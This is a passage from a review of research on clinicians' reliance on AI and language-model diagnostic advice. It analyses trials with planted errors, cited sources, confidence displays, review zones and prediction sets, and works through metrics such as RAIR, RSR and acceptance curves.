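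In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same vignettes and grid a year later, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician. The model analysed the case, compared its analysis with the physician's, pointed out disagreements and offered to discuss them. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted the vignette and their answers into the chat, and then revised or kept their answers.

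Average scores were 85% in the AI-first group, 82% in the AI-second group, and 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either AI group. (The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.)

The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own answers before they saw any advice. Their gain of about seven points therefore includes any gain from thinking about the case again. The AI-first group's advantage of about ten points doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned sessions to the two groups at random.

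Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to how they set up the model. This is plausible, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. But their physicians also had more experience with AI than those in the 2023 trial, and physicians were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

The four points for the final diagnosis and next steps come closer to measuring changed decisions. In the AI-second group, this subscore rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These counts add up to 147, one more than the number of cases. Physicians already had all four points in 61 cases before they saw the advice, so the subscore could rise only in the remaining cases, and it did in about 61% of them. Physicians gained 102 points in total and lost 13.

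Even these counts do not show whether the model's advice was right in the cases that changed, so they are not RAIR and RSR. Physicians also could not accept all of the model's advice, because it offered five diagnoses and seven next steps and the answer form had room for only three of each.

On these four points, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better than the AI-second group, possibly because the model's advice was less independent when it came second. Amoei and colleagues cite this trial, in which the model's diagnoses included all of the clinician's far more often when it answered second. Its next steps fully overlapped with the clinician's in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the physician's answer in its own analysis. When a model copies a physician's mistake anyway, the case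 looks like agreement, and the physician never gets the correct advice whose acceptance RAIR measures.

Seeing the advice first may have a downside that doesn't appear in average scores. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher named Xu reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when its explanations came first. This doesn't contradict the trial, because deferring to a model that scores 87% alone will usually raise a physician's score. The harm from deferring can be measured only in cases where the model is wrong.

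### Planted errors in optional advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested such cases in Pakistan in 2025, in a trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, other resources, or both. For 22 physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

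Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on a rubric much like Goh and colleagues'. The average score was 84.9% without planted errors and 73.3% with them, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases without planted errors and 76.1% with them, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

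These differences are averages over all six vignettes, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the score fell by about 28 points on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the vignettes with errors fell by about 40 points, and their rate of correct diagnoses fell by about 52 points. Both assumptions could be wrong. For example, a physician who noticed one error might have distrusted good advice afterwards, and one who consulted ChatGPT on one case may have ignored it on the next.

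The trial is good evidence that wrong advice led to worse answers, because it was assigned at random. However, the comparison group received mostly correct advice rather than none, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the missed benefit of correct advice. Suppose physicians would correctly diagnose 75% of the flawed vignettes on their own, 90% with good advice and 53% with bad advice. The groups would differ by 37 points, of which 22 would be harm from bad advice and 15 would be the missed benefit of good advice. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation.

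The score also does not show how often physicians accepted each error. A low score on a flawed vignette could mean that the physician copied the model's wrong diagnosis, rejected it in favour of another wrong one, or kept the right diagnosis but copied an unsuitable test. In the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers planned to treat a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias. The gap is suitable for comparing groups, but it does not give a rate of acceptance.

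To measure how often physicians accept incorrect advice, graders could list every planted error in advance and check which ones appear in each final answer. They would also need to know whether the physician had opened the recommendation for that case. The group with unaltered advice would provide a baseline. If 40% of physicians who saw a planted error repeated it, and 10% of those who had not seen it made the same mistake, the advice would account for about 30 percentage points of the 40% error rate.

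The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial prompted the commentary in which Zwaan and colleagues set out their four-zone framework. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have since tested a way to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

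### When a citation seems to support the advice

People often suggest showing physicians a model's sources to help them catch its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians use such sources with a system called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the passages it finds to a language model, and shows the model's answer with the passages the model cited. The researchers used multiple-choice questions, which lack some of the richness of free text but allowed them to calculate RAIR and RSR.

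Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all of whom had finished specialist training, answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, marked whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Of the 736 decisions, 521 (70.8%) were right before the advice and 608 (82.6%) after it. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48).

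By RSR, the physicians gave up only 17 right answers when CORA was wrong. The other six of the 23 harmful changes must have come when CORA had just confirmed the physician's right answer, a pattern with code 110 that RSR leaves out. The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians' final answers were right in 89.6% of the decisions where CORA was right and in 33.7% of those where it was wrong. By the formula for joint accuracy:

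0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337 ≈ 0.826

The physicians would have done about five points better by always accepting CORA's answer. They were still far more willing to change their minds than the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues, whose RAIR was 10%. This might be because the dermatologists were judging images, which is central to their work, or because they saw a rating without any sources.

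The overall rates conceal a large difference between cases where physicians thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer and cases where they thought none did:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right | 121 | 50 |
| Physician switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 (76.9%) | 17 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong | 23 | 25 |
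| Physician kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 (34.8%) | 23 (92.0%) |

Physicians accepted correct advice more than twice as often when a passage seemed to support it. But they abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to support incorrect advice, compared with two of 25 when none did.

Average accuracy hides this because it reflects only the net change. The gain of 11.8 percentage points is the 110 corrections minus the 23 harmful changes, divided by 736. A system that produced 87 corrections and no harmful changes would have the same average. The group with a low RSR also contains only 23 decisions, or 3% of the total. If physicians had resisted wrong advice in that group as often as they did when no passage seemed supportive, they would have kept about 21 right answers instead of eight, and final accuracy would have been 84.4%, less than two points higher.

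#### What the comparison can establish

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive passages to some physicians and unsupportive ones to others. Each physician rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the rating may partly reflect what the physician already thought of that answer. A physician who doubted their own answer might read an ambiguous passage as support for CORA's and then switch, even if the passage had little influence. Some questions may also have been harder, with more tempting wrong answers and textbook passages that were easier to misread. The study had no group that saw the same answers without citations.

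The denominators are also small. The 95% interval for RSR is 17.2% to 52.6% when a passage seemed supportive and 79.2% to 100% when none did. If three more physicians in the first group had kept their answers, its RSR would have been 48%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The reference standard could also matter, because the questions came from exam collections, whose answer keys can be out of date. If a few keys were wrong, some of the 15 physicians who switched had read the guideline correctly, even though Chanda and colleagues write that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer.

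An experiment could settle much of this by pairing right and wrong answers with different kinds of cited passages. Chanda and colleagues suggest comparing passages that support the answer, passages that only cover the same topic, passages that contradict the answer, and no citations.

#### Whether the physicians should have resisted more

Despite the low RSR, the physicians generally had reason to consider passages that seemed supportive. They judged at least one passage supportive in about 81% of the decisions where CORA was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong, so their judgment carried some information. In the 144 disagreements where a passage seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right 121 times. A physician who knew only this should usually have switched to CORA's answer. Keeping the original answer would be better only if losing a right answer were more than about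 five times as bad as keeping a wrong one.

In 75 disagreements, no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but the answer was right in 50 of them. Physicians rejected 23 of the 25 wrong answers (92%) and 33 of the 50 correct ones. They ended up with 40 right answers, ten fewer than if they had accepted all of CORA's. They seem to have treated a poor citation as stronger evidence against the answer than it was.

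The 15 lost answers are still a problem a hospital would want to fix. The physicians were asked to check the passages one at a time, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and the check often failed when they needed it. In a busy clinic, where nobody requires them to rate each source, they may check less. Chanda and colleagues recommend that systems show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. This could raise RSR without making physicians more suspicious of advice in general.

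### Good suggestions left out of the plan

A physician may accept only part of a plan, and multiple-choice questions can't capture this. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scores plans one action at a time. The researchers built 100 cases from questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and listed the tests, drugs, referrals and other actions that someone might recommend for each. At least three physicians rated every action from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out).

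Leaving out an appropriate action is an *error of omission*, and recommending a harmful one is an *error of commission*. For a simple urinary infection, omitting the antibiotic would be an omission and prescribing opioids would be a commission. The scoring combines two measures:

- *recall*, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes
- *precision*, the share of the plan's rated actions that are appropriate

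Both measures weight mild errors by 1, moderate errors by 8 and severe errors by 24. Partly correct actions, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, receive half credit. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, one with a weight of 8 and two with a weight of 1, for a total of 34. A physician who omits the action worth 8 has a recall of 26/34 and perfect precision, so F1 is 0.87. A physician who chooses all four but adds a moderately harmful action has perfect recall and a precision of 34/42, so F1 is 0.89. Omitting a useful action and adding a harmful one therefore result in nearly equal scores.

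Wu and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately for models working alone. Following a model's plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

A 2026 version of the paper adds a randomised trial with 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. They scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but still below leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues report the physicians' F1 scores and the suggestions that physicians left out, but do not separate harmful actions from omissions. The trial therefore does not show whether AI led physicians to add more harmful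 actions.

Many physicians used the model little or not at all. Seventy-two of the 101 sent GPT-5.4 at least one message, about the same share as consulted ChatGPT in the Pakistani trial. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Plans written with AI scored higher than plans written without it, and this difference was larger than the difference between the assigned conditions. Actual use was not randomized, so part of the larger difference may come from which physicians chose to use AI and on which cases.

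In the transcripts of the 222 cases where physicians and GPT-5.4 exchanged messages, the model often recommended appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues rescored the plans as if physicians had added all of the model's recommendations. These combined plans scored higher than the physicians' actual plans and higher than GPT-5.4's advice alone, so physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model had missed.

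Some of this apparent under-reliance may not reflect rejected advice. A physician may have overlooked an action in a long reply, or considered it too obvious to write down. The automated grader also often scores an implied action as an omission. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which Wu and colleagues say generalists may not see as part of the task. It would help to record why physicians left out each suggestion and to have them mark each one as accepted, changed or rejected.

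The F1 score also makes adding every recommendation look better than it would be in practice. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary but safe test lowers F1 only slightly, even if the patient has to pay for it and take a day off work. Still, the result shows that, by the experts' ratings, the good advice physicians left out outweighed the bad advice they would have added by accepting everything.

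### Newer models and rarer errors

Models newer than those in these trials are now in use. Goh and Everett and their colleagues tested GPT-4, the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, and Wu and colleagues gave physicians GPT-5.4. Of the eight models Bokov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-Sol did best on every part of a written second opinion.

Better models will probably make it harder to measure how well physicians reject wrong advice. CORA was wrong on about 14% of the questions eligible for Chanda and colleagues' study when it used Llama-4 Scout, and on 7% of a slightly larger set when it used GPT-5. If physicians had used the GPT-5 version and nothing else had changed, the study would have had about 25 decisions for calculating RSR instead of 48, and perhaps a dozen in which a passage seemed to support the wrong answer. Researchers would need about twice as many physicians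 to get an equally precise estimate, or they would have to plant errors that a current model might no longer make.

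## Experiments in which the system shows how sure it is

When AI errors are rare, clinicians need a way to tell which advice to check. Many systems therefore show a percentage, a colour or a warning beside each answer. Clinicians use this information well if they accept advice more often when it is more likely to be right, and weigh that likelihood against their own chance of being right.

Suppose a clinician is 70% sure that a bone is intact, and an AI gives a 90% probability that it is broken. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, and the clinician and the AI relied on independent evidence, the odds in the AI's favour are:

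(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 3.9

The AI then has about a 79% chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the clinician should accept the advice whenever the AI's confidence is higher than their own, although that threshold would move if one of the two possible mistakes were much worse than the other. The AI's confidence must also be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 80% of the advice it gives at 80% confidence is correct.

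### The acceptance curve

An *acceptance curve* compares clinicians' behaviour with this ideal. Researchers group cases by the AI's stated confidence and plot how often clinicians accepted the advice and how often it was right in each group. The clearest version uses only cases where the clinician and the AI initially disagreed.

The table shows an invented example with 600 yes-or-no cases, 200 at each confidence level. The AI is calibrated. The clinicians are right 70% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent of the AI's.

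| Stated confidence | Initial disagreements | AI right | Clinicians accepted the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 | 36 (39%) | 46 (50%) |
| 75% | 80 | 45 (56%) | 44 (55%) |
| 90% | 68 | 54 (79%) | 41 (60%) |

The clinicians were barely more likely to accept advice that contradicted them when the AI showed more confidence, although the AI's accuracy doubled as its confidence rose. Their caution looks about right only in the overall figures, where they accepted 55% of the advice that contradicted them and 56% of that advice was correct.

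Clinicians who could always tell right advice from wrong would accept 39% of the advice at the lowest confidence level and 79% at the highest. Clinicians who knew only the stated confidence should accept none at the lowest level and all of it at the other two. So an acceptance rate of 50% is probably too high at the lowest level, and 60% is probably too low at the highest. If the clinicians' choices within each level were unrelated to whether the advice was right, they would decide about 125 of the 240 disagreements correctly. Following the stated confidence would raise that to 155, which would increase accuracy across all 600 cases by five percentage points.

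Even though the AI is calibrated, it is right less often in these disagreements than its stated confidence suggests, because an objection from a clinician who is usually right is evidence against the advice. Comparing acceptance directly with stated confidence would make it seem that clinicians accepted too little at the 60% level, when they probably accepted too much.

Suppose the AI is overconfident, and its advice at 75% confidence is right only 60% of the time. Clinicians who accept all of it will be right in 36 of 92 disagreements, but they would have been right in 56 if they had kept their own answers. Accepting the advice was reasonable given the confidence displayed, so the hospital should correct the display before it retrains the clinicians. If the display is accurate and the acceptance curve is still flat, the problem is how clinicians use the displayed confidence.

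Calibration alone does not make a display useful. A system that is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but clinicians can't use that figure to decide which answers to check.

Language models raise a further problem because their confidence is often only a number they write when asked. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of overconfidence when clinical information is missing, adds expressions of uncertainty to medical questions without changing the clinical content or correct answers. This isolates the effect of the wording on the model's confidence and calibration.

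### Clinicians who saw the AI's confidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although showing them clinical context did. According to DHInsights, the radiologists' diagnoses got better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. In principle, an uncertain prediction should do no harm, because a radiologist can disregard it. A flat acceptance curve would produce this pattern, since it gives uncertain predictions too much influence.

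Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight overall and treated them as independent of their own information. Assuming independence makes agreement look more convincing than it is. If a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of pneumonia at 80%, starting from even odds, independent evidence would raise the combined probability to 94%, but if both are reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray, it should stay close to 80%.

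In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with advice from an AI that was 81% accurate. Showing a confidence below 90% lowered agreement by 0.19 points on a five-point scale and slowed decisions, compared with showing no percentage. Showing a confidence of 90% or more had no significant effect on either.

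Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and attribute this to over-reliance. The published numbers do not support that conclusion well. In their analyses of trust, agreement and time, the effects of low and high confidence have nearly equal standard errors. For accuracy, the published effects and p-values imply standard errors of about 21 percentage points for low confidence and 0.6 for high confidence, which is implausible for the same clinicians and images. If the two p-values were swapped, both standard errors would be about 3.7 points, and the significant result would be an 8.7-point drop with low-confidence advice. If the two effects were swapped instead, the significant drop would still be with high-confidence advice, but it would be 8.7 points.

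The design would make either result hard to interpret. The clinicians saw the version without percentages before the others, so practice could have affected accuracy. The AI was presumably less confident about harder images, so difficulty could also have affected it. A stronger experiment would show different clinicians the same image and advice but vary the confidence level displayed with it.

The same problem affects a 2026 chest imaging study described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The odds of effective collaboration were 3.82 times as high when the language model was more confident. But a calibrated model is right more often when it is confident, so results could improve even if readers ignored its confidence. Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions and more likely to accept incorrect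 ones, much like the supportive-looking citations that Chanda and colleagues studied.

Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage does not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave student and qualified radiographers heatmaps and AI diagnoses with percentage confidence for bone X-rays. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students judged images showing disease or injury.

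### A traffic light for language-model advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a stronger signal in a 2026 randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a rating of each one, shown as a number and a traffic light, and a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks.

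According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The light was not a fully independent second opinion, because GPT-5.1 was helping to rate recommendations from its own system.

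Physicians who saw the notice and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three vignettes with errors, scores on those rose by about 15 points. Because physicians were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the combination helped, although the interval includes very small benefits.

The trial can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the traffic light, or the effect of the colour from that of the number beside it. A trial with four groups (neither, notice only, light only, and both) could separate the effects of the notice and the light, but with 72 physicians each group would have only 18.

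The score also combines several possible changes in behaviour. Physicians may have rejected more of the errors, accepted more of the good advice, or worked more carefully because the screen warned them. To tell these apart, researchers would need to report how often physicians accepted correct and incorrect advice under each colour. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the benefit across the different signals, a first step towards an acceptance curve. A group that saw the same colours assigned to cases at random would show whether physicians benefited from the information or only from being warned.

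The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and the light may also work less well on natural errors. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake on its own, it may be more likely to rate that answer highly, and the other two rating models may make the same mistake.

### Why fewer overrides can be worse

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a confidence-based framework reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% for diagnoses with 90–99% confidence. No clinician accepted or rejected anything in the study, so these figures don't show that clinicians came to trust the AI.

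A language model, Qwen 2.5, generated diagnoses for 6,689 hospital cases of cardiovascular disease. A formula then decided which diagnoses to "override":

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Confidence is the model's own rating of its diagnosis. Similarity measures how closely the wording matches the diagnosis in the patient's record, and the length score favors diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The formula overrides a diagnosis if its score falls below a threshold. The weights and threshold depend on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation was.

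For the clearest explanations, the weights are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis with maximum confidence, a suitable length and a similarity of only 0.1 would score:

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.73

The formula would easily accept it, even though it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis. The override rate is therefore low at high confidence largely because the formula usually gives confidence the most weight. The fall from 87.64% came from adjusting the formula's settings, and a threshold of zero would have eliminated overrides. The formula also couldn't be used unchanged on a new patient, because it needs the correct diagnosis to calculate similarity.

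Even with real clinicians, the override rate, like the agreement rate, would not show whether the advice they rejected was wrong. If an AI is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and clinicians override it in 333, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the accepted advice could be right. Yu and colleagues say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when setting the thresholds, but they do not report how many accepted diagnoses were correct. They plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians.

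### Marking cases for human review

A system can mark the cases that a clinician needs to judge, instead of showing a percentage for every case. Healthcare in Europe describes a 63-year-old woman whom two radiologists recalled after a mammogram. The AI's score of 44 was too low for a recall, but its uncertainty rating of 0.98 marked the prediction as uncertain. A system that sent uncertain cases to radiologists would have left the decision to them.

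Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose a method called SA-ROC for setting the boundaries. A hospital first chooses how reliable positive and negative results must be. The method then searches past cases for two cut-offs on the AI's risk score:

- above the upper cut-off, the share of patients who have the disease meets the target for ruling it in
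- below the lower cut-off, the share who do not have the disease meets the target for ruling it out
- between them is a "Gray Zone", where a clinician must review the case

Kim and colleagues applied this to two commercial mammography systems and 1,000 past cases, 40% of them with cancer. The first system was better at ranking cancers above healthy cases (an AUC of 0.928, where 1 is perfect, against 0.882). But when the hospital allowed no missed cancers in the rule-out zone, the first system could rule out only 167 cases and the second 290, so the first would have left radiologists with more work.

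At that setting, the lower cut-off depends on the single cancer with the lowest score, so one unusual case can greatly shrink the zone. This setting also does not guarantee that the system will catch every future cancer. If new cancers resemble the 400 in the sample, about one in 401 would score lower than all of them. Where five in every 1,000 women have cancer, the system would miss about one cancer for every 80,000 women screened, but the rate could be higher if the sample was unrepresentative.

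Prevalence has a much larger effect on the rule-in zone. In a group where 40% of the women have cancer, 95% of the cases in that zone might be cancers. In a population where 0.5% of women have cancer, only about 13% of the cases in the zone would be, assuming the scores otherwise behave the same way. A hospital therefore has to set the zones using patients like its own. The targets also apply to each zone as a whole. A rule-out zone of 1,000 patients that meets a 99% target can contain ten cancers, and all ten could be among the 100 patients closest to the boundary.

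Kim and colleagues found that radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they often flagged healthy women. They suggest that the AI could help reduce needless recalls. However, at the strictest setting, the rule-out zone contains no cancers and the rule-in zone contains only cancers, so accuracy measures how well radiologists avoid false alarms in the first and misses in the second. Making more false alarms than misses may also be reasonable when a miss is much more harmful.

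#### Measuring the joint result

A review zone requires at least three measures: how often clinicians accept advice outside it, how accurate they are inside it, and how much work it creates. Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases fall outside the zone, where the AI is right 98% of the time, and clinicians are right in 80% of the 300 cases inside. If they accept all the advice outside the zone, overall accuracy is:

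(700 × 0.98 + 300 × 0.80) / 1,000 = 92.6%

If they instead reject 10% of the advice outside the zone, regardless of whether it is right, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions falls to 85.9%. At five minutes each, the cases in the zone take 25 hours. Spending one minute checking each of the other cases would add nearly 12 hours.

Researchers should compare the 80% with how clinicians judge the same cases without the label, because cases in the zone are probably harder than average. The label could make clinicians more careful, and a "safe" label could make them stop checking. Kim and colleagues call for user studies of both effects and suggest hiding the safety label until the clinician asks for it or has entered a provisional diagnosis.

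*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) finds that letting an AI decide the clearest cases could improve on radiologists alone, even when the AI is no better than they are overall. The calculation replaces the radiologists' decisions on those cases with the AI's and keeps their original readings of the rest. It therefore assumes they would read the remaining cases the same way if the AI decided the clearest ones, which a trial would have to test.

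### Withheld answers and prediction sets

A system can also give no answer when it is uncertain. Developers often report its accuracy on the cases it answers, but Konuk et al. point out that this leaves out what happens to the unanswered cases. They propose evaluating the AI and the doctor who receives those cases as one system.

Withholding answers can make clinicians look worse at catching errors even when fewer errors get through. In the earlier example of 200 X-ray cases, clinicians ended up with the right answer in 13 of the 40 cases where the AI was wrong, so 27 errors got through. Suppose the AI withholds 50 answers, 30 of which would have been wrong. Ten wrong answers remain, and because the AI gives them confidently, clinicians reject only two. Their rejection rate falls from 32.5% to 20%, but only eight AI errors get through. If they accept correct advice as often as before, they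 will be right in about 130 of the 150 answered cases. To match the original total of 159 correct answers, they must get 29 of the 50 withheld cases right.

The system can also show a *prediction set*, a list of the diagnoses that remain plausible. A common method, *conformal prediction*, uses past cases to decide how long the list should be. Suppose developers have 99 past cases and want the list to contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. They look up the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each case, then find the highest cut-off that 90 of the 99 probabilities reach, perhaps 15%. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. If new patients resemble the past ones, the list will meet the 90% target on average.

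That average is taken over both patients and possible samples of past cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the average may encourage clinicians to rely on samples that are too small. With only 19 past cases and a 90% target, about one hospital in 20 would get a cut-off whose lists contain the right answer less than 77% of the time. With 999 past cases, the 77% rises to 88%.

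*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested prediction sets on cancer classification. When the model's top answer was wrong, the set contained the right one 79.7% of the time. In one breast cancer case, the set showed that the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, was uncertain and needed another test. This could be more useful than a single wrong label. However, the 79.7% figure does not reflect the size of the sets, and a set that listed every possible answer would always contain the right one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with several experts' labels for the same images and found that the sets often included unlikely classes.

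Clinicians also have to choose from the list. Suppose a model's top answer is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its list contains the right answer in 80 of the other 100. Clinicians who would otherwise have followed the top answer gain 40 correct decisions if they choose correctly in half of those 80 cases, but they lose 45 if the list leads them to abandon a correct top answer in 5% of the 900.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. Clinicians cannot tell from a 90% target how likely each diagnosis on the list is, so they could reasonably use the same list in different ways. The usual definition of acceptance is also too broad here, because choosing any diagnosis on the list would count as accepting the advice. Studies would need to report how long the lists are, how often clinicians choose correctly when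 the list contains the answer, and how often they look beyond the list when it does not.

These papers mostly evaluate the prediction sets rather than the decisions clinicians make with them. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a randomised trial as future work. The trial would compare radiologists' accuracy and decision time with and without the system, and would include both experts and novices.

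## Rates broken down by type of case

A single rate averages over stated confidence and other factors that may affect how clinicians respond to advice. Cases can also be divided by whether the AI missed a disease or raised a false alarm, how hard the case is, how much harm a mistake would do, which group the patient belongs to, and how experienced the clinician is.

Suppose two hospitals use the same software to read X-rays, and each studies 100 cases that the software got wrong. Hospital A has set the software to flag anything doubtful, so most of the errors there are false alarms. Hospital B uses a stricter setting, so more of the errors there are misses.

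| AI error | Hospital A: errors | Hospital A: rejected | Hospital B: errors | Hospital B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 90 | 81 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Miss | 10 | 1 (10%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Two hospitals can report different overall rates even if their clinicians behave in the same way. Suppose clinicians at both hospitals reject 90% of the AI's false alarms but only 10% of its misses. Hospital A, where 90% of the AI's errors are false alarms, would report that its clinicians reject 82% of wrong advice. Hospital B, where half the errors are false alarms, would report 50%. If training raised B's rates to 94% for false alarms and 20% for misses, its overall rate would be 57%, still far below A's, although its clinicians would now be better than A's at rejecting both kinds of error. A fair comparison applies each hospital's rates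 to the same mix of errors. With A's mix, B's trained clinicians would reject 86.6% of wrong advice, compared with 82% for A's clinicians.

### Misses and false alarms

Real data can be just as unbalanced. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 misses (38%), counting AI and human first readers together. The combined rate is 48%, and it would still have been 43% if they had caught none of the missed cancers.

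The sample contained a far higher proportion of cancer cases than ordinary screening does. At the 0.6% prevalence that Sossavi and colleagues use for a screening population, the same first readers would produce about 330 false alarms for every miss, so the combined rate would depend almost entirely on false alarms.

Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on coarse benign calcium deposits, 46% on fine ones, and 21% on benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked.

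Clinicians sometimes reject an AI's misses more often than its false alarms. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists whether 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. They deliberately included four AI misses and eight false alarms, and analysed the answers of five radiologists. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, the radiologists failed to order a scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 21% to 33% of the time with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's result. On the eight healthy X-rays that the AI called abnormal, they ordered an unnecessary scan 51% of the time without AI and 81% to 86% with it. They therefore rejected at least two-thirds of the misses but no more than a fifth of the false alarms, perhaps because they thought an unnecessary scan was safer than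 a missed cancer. Each of these figures comes from only 20 or 40 readings.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which tested non-experts on a simulated medical task, found no difference in how often they followed the AI's misses and its false alarms. One explanation it offers is that the participants may have considered both errors equally bad, whereas physicians know that the consequences differ.

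Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on one type of case falls. The student radiographers studied by Rainey and colleagues became 4.4 percentage points more accurate overall with AI feedback, but 3.4 points less accurate on images that showed disease. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's uncertain advice made clinicians more accurate than showing all its advice, but led them to miss more disease. Compared with using no AI, the miss rate was 13 points higher among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and two points higher among the 78 who had.

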